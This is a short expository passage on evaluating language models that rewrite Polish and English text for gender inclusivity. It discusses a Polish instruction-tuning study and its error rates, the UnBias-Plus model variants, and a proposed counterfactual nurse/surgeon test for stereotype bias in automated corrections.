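The Polish study *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* uses texts that resemble what people might submit, including laws, news and transcripts. The system has to change generic masculine nouns but keep those that refer to men. The scoring treats different ways of writing a masculine and feminine pair as equivalent, ignores word order, and counts only the words that should have changed or did change.

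Before fine-tuning, the best model, Bielik-11B, had an F1 score of 0.52 out of 100. Fine-tuning on about 23,500 examples raised this to 68.68, with a precision of 72.68 and a recall of 65.09. Judged against the reference corrections, about a quarter of the words it introduced were wrong, and it missed about a third of those it should have introduced. These error rates can help users decide how much to check the tool's output.

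The study concludes that its approach embeds gender inclusivity into language models. It tested the tuned model on proofreading, translation and general knowledge, but did not test whether the model still uses masculine generics when it answers an ordinary question.

*UnBias-Plus* offers several versions of its model because some users want cautious edits and others want it to mark as many biased passages as possible. A single overall score would not show how the versions differ in this respect.

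A model's own bias can still affect its editing, and a correction test could measure this too. For example, the test could include the invented sentence "A nurse should check her notes before each visit", a version with "his", and the same two sentences about a surgeon. All four need the same correction. If a tool corrects "his" but not "her" in the nurse sentences, a stereotype about nurses is probably affecting its edits.
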